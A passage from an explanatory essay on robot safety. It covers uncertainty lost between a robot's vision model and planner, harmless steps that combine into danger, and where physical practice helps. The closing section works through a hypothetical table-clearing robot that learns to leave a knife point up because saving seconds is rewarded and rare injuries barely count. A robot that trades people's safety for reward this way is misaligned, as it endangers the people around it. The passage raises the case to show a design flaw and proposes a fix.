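Their other two points are about longer tasks. Like Feng and colleagues, they argue that errors spread from one part of a robot to the next, and they add that the parts rarely pass on how uncertain they are. If the vision model is only 60% sure that the glass is half empty but the planner receives just "half empty", the robot will move as fast as if the estimate were certain. They also argue that safe steps can combine into something dangerous. A robot might push a chair under a window to clear the floor, then open the window because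 the kitchen is hot. Each step makes sense by itself, but together they mean a toddler could climb out.

Better reasoning could still help, so Ma and colleagues go too far if they mean that it doesn't. A better model could notice the chair, or tell the VLA to move slowly because the glass is nearly full. ASIMOV-Agentic tests a similar ability by checking whether a model asks for help when unsure. But a planner that produces only text can't make up for a VLA that moves the glass too roughly.

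### Which failures physical practice could reduce

Physical practice could help least with failures of hazard knowledge. Leading models already named the likely injury in more than nine out of ten written scenarios, and a robot could learn the rest from more reports. The exception is knowledge about the robot's own body. A robot with a clamp gripper could pick up a few hundred wooden spoons and plastic jugs to learn which ones swing round in its grip, and its mistakes would be harmless. Jindal and colleagues found this kind of error most often, and practice with a real gripper would probably help more than reading about grippers.

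Physical trial and error can safely correct some failures of perception but not others. A robot that doesn't notice a plastic cup behind a jug will knock the cup over and get immediate feedback, and its cameras will have recorded what the cup looked like beforehand. But it can't safely learn to notice toddlers by bumping into them. Engineers could use a soft dummy instead, or train the robot on recordings in which people have marked the danger. Recordings would also help with the gap between text and video, and they can include accidents that nobody would stage with a real robot.

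Practice can reduce failures of movement, such as gripping too loosely or tilting a glass. Real robots have improved at similar skills within an hour of practice. But it can take hundreds of attempts, so the robot should practice with objects it can safely drop.

Physical practice helps much less when the robot knows about a danger, sees it and ignores it, because ignoring a danger usually goes unpunished. Suppose turning the steak knife point down takes 3 seconds, which costs the table-clearing robot 3 points, and leaving it point up injures someone once in 1,000 evenings. If $C$ is the penalty for an injury, turning the knife over is worth it on average only when

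$$\frac{C}{1000} > 3$$

so the penalty has to be more than 3,000 points. Even with a penalty of a million points, the robot would on average get through about 1,000 evenings before the first injury, and on each of the others practice would reward it for saving 3 seconds.

Engineers could instead penalise the robot for leaving the knife point up, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Jindal and colleagues did something similar when they penalised their model for pointing to a forbidden object. The robot could then practise with a blunt knife in an empty kitchen and get feedback every evening. It would be learning by physical trial and error, but the engineers would already have to know about the danger to set the penalty.
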